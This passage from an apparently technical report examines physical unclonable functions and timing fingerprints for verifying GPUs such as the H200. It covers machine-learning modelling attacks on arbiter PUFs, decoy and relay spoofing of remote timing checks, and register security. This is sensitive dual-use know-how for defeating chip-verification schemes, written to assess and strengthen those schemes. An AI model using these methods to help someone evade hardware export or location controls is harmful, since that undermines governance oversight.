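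The best-studied strong PUF, the *arbiter PUF*, also races two electrical signals through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and a circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 18 billion billion, which is far too many to record.

But the delays simply add up. For *k* stages, the time between the two arrivals is

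Δ = *w*₁Φ₁ + *w*₂Φ₂ + … + *w*ₖΦₖ + *w*ₖ₊₁.

The *w* values are constants set by the chip's delays. Each Φᵢ is calculated from the challenge bits from position *i* onwards, and is −1 if an odd number of them are 1, and +1 otherwise. The PUF outputs 1 if Δ is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

Suppose a PUF has two stages and its *w* values are 3, −5 and 1 picoseconds. The challenge 00 gives Δ = 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. The challenge 01 gives Δ = −3 + 5 + 1 = 3, so the output is 1. Anyone who knows the three values can also calculate the outputs for 10 and 11. For a PUF with 64 stages, 65 values are enough to predict all 18 billion billion outputs.

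An attacker can collect some of the PUF's answers and, without measuring any delays, use *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method, to adjust the *w* values until the formula reproduces those answers as well as possible. The fitted values may differ from the chip's true delays and still predict its answers well. *PUF Modeling Attacks* (Rührmair and Sölter, 2014) collects results for several designs.

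| Design | Source of the answers | Answers used | Training time | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, 64 stages | Real chip | 6,500 | 0.76 s | 99% |
| Five arbiters combined, 64 stages | Real chip | 78,000 | 18 minutes | 99% |
| Five arbiters combined, 128 stages | Simulation | 500,000 | 16.6 hours | 99% |
| Five arbiters combined, each with a scrambled challenge, 128 stages | Simulation | 1,000,000 | 267 days | 99% |

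The combined designs XOR the arbiters' outputs, so the answer is 1 if an odd number of arbiters output 1. The attack time grows exponentially with the number of arbiters, but the answers become less reliable, which limits how many arbiters a designer can add. If each arbiter repeats its answer 95% of the time, five combined repeat theirs about 80% of the time, and ten about 67%.

Rührmair and Sölter cite an estimate that eight combined arbiters with 512 stages would be reliable enough to use and still resist the attacks of the time. According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), later neural networks predicted several of the harder arbiter designs from fewer answers and at larger sizes than earlier attacks. *PA-PUF* (2022), which proposes a new arbiter design, says that machine learning can efficiently model nearly all delay-based PUFs.

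Some recent designs have resisted the attacks their developers tried. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) reports that decision trees learned all of its PUF's training answers but predicted only 50.37% of the bits in new answers, about as good as guessing. This is little evidence of how the PUF would fare against other methods. Decision trees are bad at learning rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even, and the arbiter PUF follows such a rule. Rührmair and Sölter say that someone who knows how a PUF works can usually find a suitable formula fairly easily.

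### Which parts of the attack carry over to GPUs

The owner of an accelerator has all the access this attack needs, but collecting answers takes longer than it does with an arbiter PUF. Arbiter PUFs run at a few million cycles a second, while each H200 race takes 2.9 seconds. At that speed, collecting 6,500 answers would take about five hours, 78,000 two and a half days, and a million 34 days. The holder might need fewer answers, though, because each race returns a long list of positions instead of a single bit.

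The attacker also needs a formula that relates the answer to the seed and the chip's fixed properties. The additive model in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* resembles the arbiter's sum of delays, but it describes SMs running one at a time. Nobody has tested whether such a simple formula can describe the H200's race.

A holder with thousands of H200s could develop the formula on all of them, and would then need only a few measurements to fit it to the chip about to be moved. Tee and Happel allow for this in their security requirement, which assumes that the adversary may have other GPUs' responses to the same seed.

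The models that Rührmair and colleagues trained predicted the PUFs' responses more reliably than the PUFs are known to repeat them, so a verifier tolerant enough to accept the real PUFs would also have accepted the models. No one has measured how closely a model can predict an H200's fingerprint, or how long the prediction would take. Predicting an arbiter PUF's response takes 65 additions, whereas a model of the H200 race would have to work through every round before the deadline.

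*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* recommends that PUF studies report how many answers an attack needs, as well as its accuracy. For the H200 race, this number would show how long a holder must keep a chip before moving it. That time would only be an upper limit, since a better attack might need fewer answers.

A *controlled PUF* has extra circuits that hash each answer before it leaves the chip, which stops an attacker from learning the formula unless they can probe the signals inside. An ordinary GPU lacks these circuits, so its holder can run the same race without the hash. A manufacturer could add them to future chips, but the circuits would also have to correct errors, because a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. Requiring new circuits would also give up the main attraction of a timing fingerprint, which is that it works on existing chips.

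### PUFs from GPU errors

Researchers have also looked for PUFs in ordinary processors without using races. Li, Fu and Luo (2015) proposed turning a GPU's manufacturing variation into a stable string of bits. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen developed tools to search for PUFs in standard PC components, including processor registers (*Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, 2015).

In *G-PUF*, Forlin, Husemann and colleagues (2020) used the errors of an overclocked GPU as a fingerprint. About one bit in ten changed between runs. This need not prevent recognition, because in a string of 1,000 bits the genuine GPU would differ from its record in about 100 places, while two unrelated random strings would differ in about 500.

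It is less clear how much two GPUs differ. *G-PUF* gives a *uniformity* of 55.61%, where uniformity normally means the share of 1s in an answer. Li and Merchant's survey gives almost the same figure, 56%, for the difference between devices, so it may have relabelled the uniformity figure. A design based on overclocking errors is also weak in practice because the errors are likely to change with voltage and temperature, which the holder controls.

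### Whose clock times the answer

If a decoy forwards challenges to the genuine chip, the answers are genuine and only the delay is wrong. The verifier must measure that delay with its own clock, because a running time reported by the chip would look normal even if the chip were on another continent.

The chip's own clock is much more precise, though. The two L40s differed by about 12 clock cycles at a typical SM, or 5 nanoseconds, which no one can see across the internet in a single read. To detect this difference from a distance, the verifier could have one SM read from the cache two million times in a row. The reads would take about 0.22 seconds, and the difference would grow to

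2,000,000 × 5 ns = 10 ms.

Measuring all 142 SMs this way would take about half a minute.

But this protection against deception removes most of the fingerprint's ability to identify a card. The verifier can't see which SM did the reading, so a decoy L40 could use its fastest SM every time and wait before answering to imitate the slower ones. The decoy would fail only where the registered card has an SM faster than any of the decoy's. The verifier would learn that the answering card is fast enough, but little about which card it is.

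A number reported by the device can still be useful if the holder can't predict it. In the H200 race, the holder can use software to change the reported order, but has no reason to without knowing the right one. The verifier then only has to time the whole run on its own clock.

The verifier also has to decide how much of the measured time to attribute to the network. Monfared and colleagues' procedure subtracts a fixed allowance from each round and compares the average with a limit. If the verifier bases the allowance on earlier replies, a holder who made those replies late gains spare time in every later check. A verifier concerned with location should base it on the known distance instead. Averaging can also obscure occasional forwarding. If the decoy forwards one challenge in ten and each forwarding adds 40 ms, the average rises by only 4 ms.

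A trusted timer beside the GPU would avoid network jitter. Monfared and colleagues consider a setting in which the host computer is tamper-resistant and the GPU is untrusted. Such a host could time the GPU to within microseconds and report the result to the distant verifier. But the verifier would need to know that the report came from the right host, most likely by checking a cryptographic key, which the holder might extract.

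### Keeping the records up to date

Accelerators stay in use for years, but the longest follow-up of a GPU fingerprint in the table, DrawnApart's, lasted about 130 days. Transistors slow down slightly with age, so a chip's timing may drift away from its record. With a fixed trait, the verifier could replace the stored fingerprint after every successful check, as Jana and Kasera did with clock skew. A dishonest holder could then change the reported fingerprint a little each time until it matched a decoy's. To prevent that, the verifier should keep the original record and limit the total change. Replacing old records is harder with seeds because each seed is used once, so the records for the last seeds in a five-year supply would be five years old when the verifier first used them.

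Repairs change some fingerprints but not others. If a workshop moves a chip to a new circuit board, the clock crystal changes but the set of disabled SMs doesn't. A dead chip is a bigger problem because it can't run a fingerprinting program. A holder could move a working chip abroad and hand in a broken one with a copied label. Inspectors would then need another physical way to identify the broken chip, or the scheme would depend on labels again.

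Driver updates can also change a fingerprint, and the verifier can't test future drivers when it registers a chip. If an update affects every chip of a model in the same way, for instance by renumbering the SMs, the verifier can measure the change on a few chips of its own and correct all the records. If the update affects each chip differently, the verifier has to register every chip again, when the holders already have the chips.

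Data centres also divide GPUs among customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one GPU into parts, and a program in one part can't use the SMs in another. The H200 race needs a thread from every SM, so either the operator would have to stop all the customers' work on that GPU, or the verifier would have to register each possible part separately. Sharing a GPU without splitting it affects timing. Monfared and colleagues found that their hash puzzles took longer on the T4 while a language model was running, and that a 9 GB model slowed them more than a 2 GB one. A time limit set on an idle GPU could therefore reject an honest holder whose GPU is busy.

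Pausing a GPU for three seconds a day takes up little computing time. But a large training job often has to wait for its slowest GPU, so checking thousands of GPUs one after another could delay the job for hours. Checking them all at once would delay it only briefly.

### Who registers the chips and guards the records

The manufacturer is the obvious party to register chips, since it already tests each one before sale. But at nearly 12 hours per chip, registering a million H200s in a year would keep about 1,300 test positions running continuously. Because the manufacturer also sells to the companies under inspection, a government might want its own staff present to confirm that the chips it tests are the ones it sells.

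The verifier needs only a public key to check a signature, and it can publish that key safely, but it has to keep a fingerprint register secret. It could limit the damage from a leak by dividing the seeds among several offices, so that a leak at one office wouldn't expose the seeds held by the others.

An insider who can edit the register could do more lasting harm by replacing a chip's record with a decoy's. The verifier could guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the register when registration ends. The hash would reveal later changes without disclosing the seeds.

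Governments that didn't trust one another couldn't safely share one register, because any of them could leak it. Each could keep its own seeds instead, but registration time would grow in proportion to the number of governments. Five governments with 1,800 seeds each would need about 58 hours with every chip.
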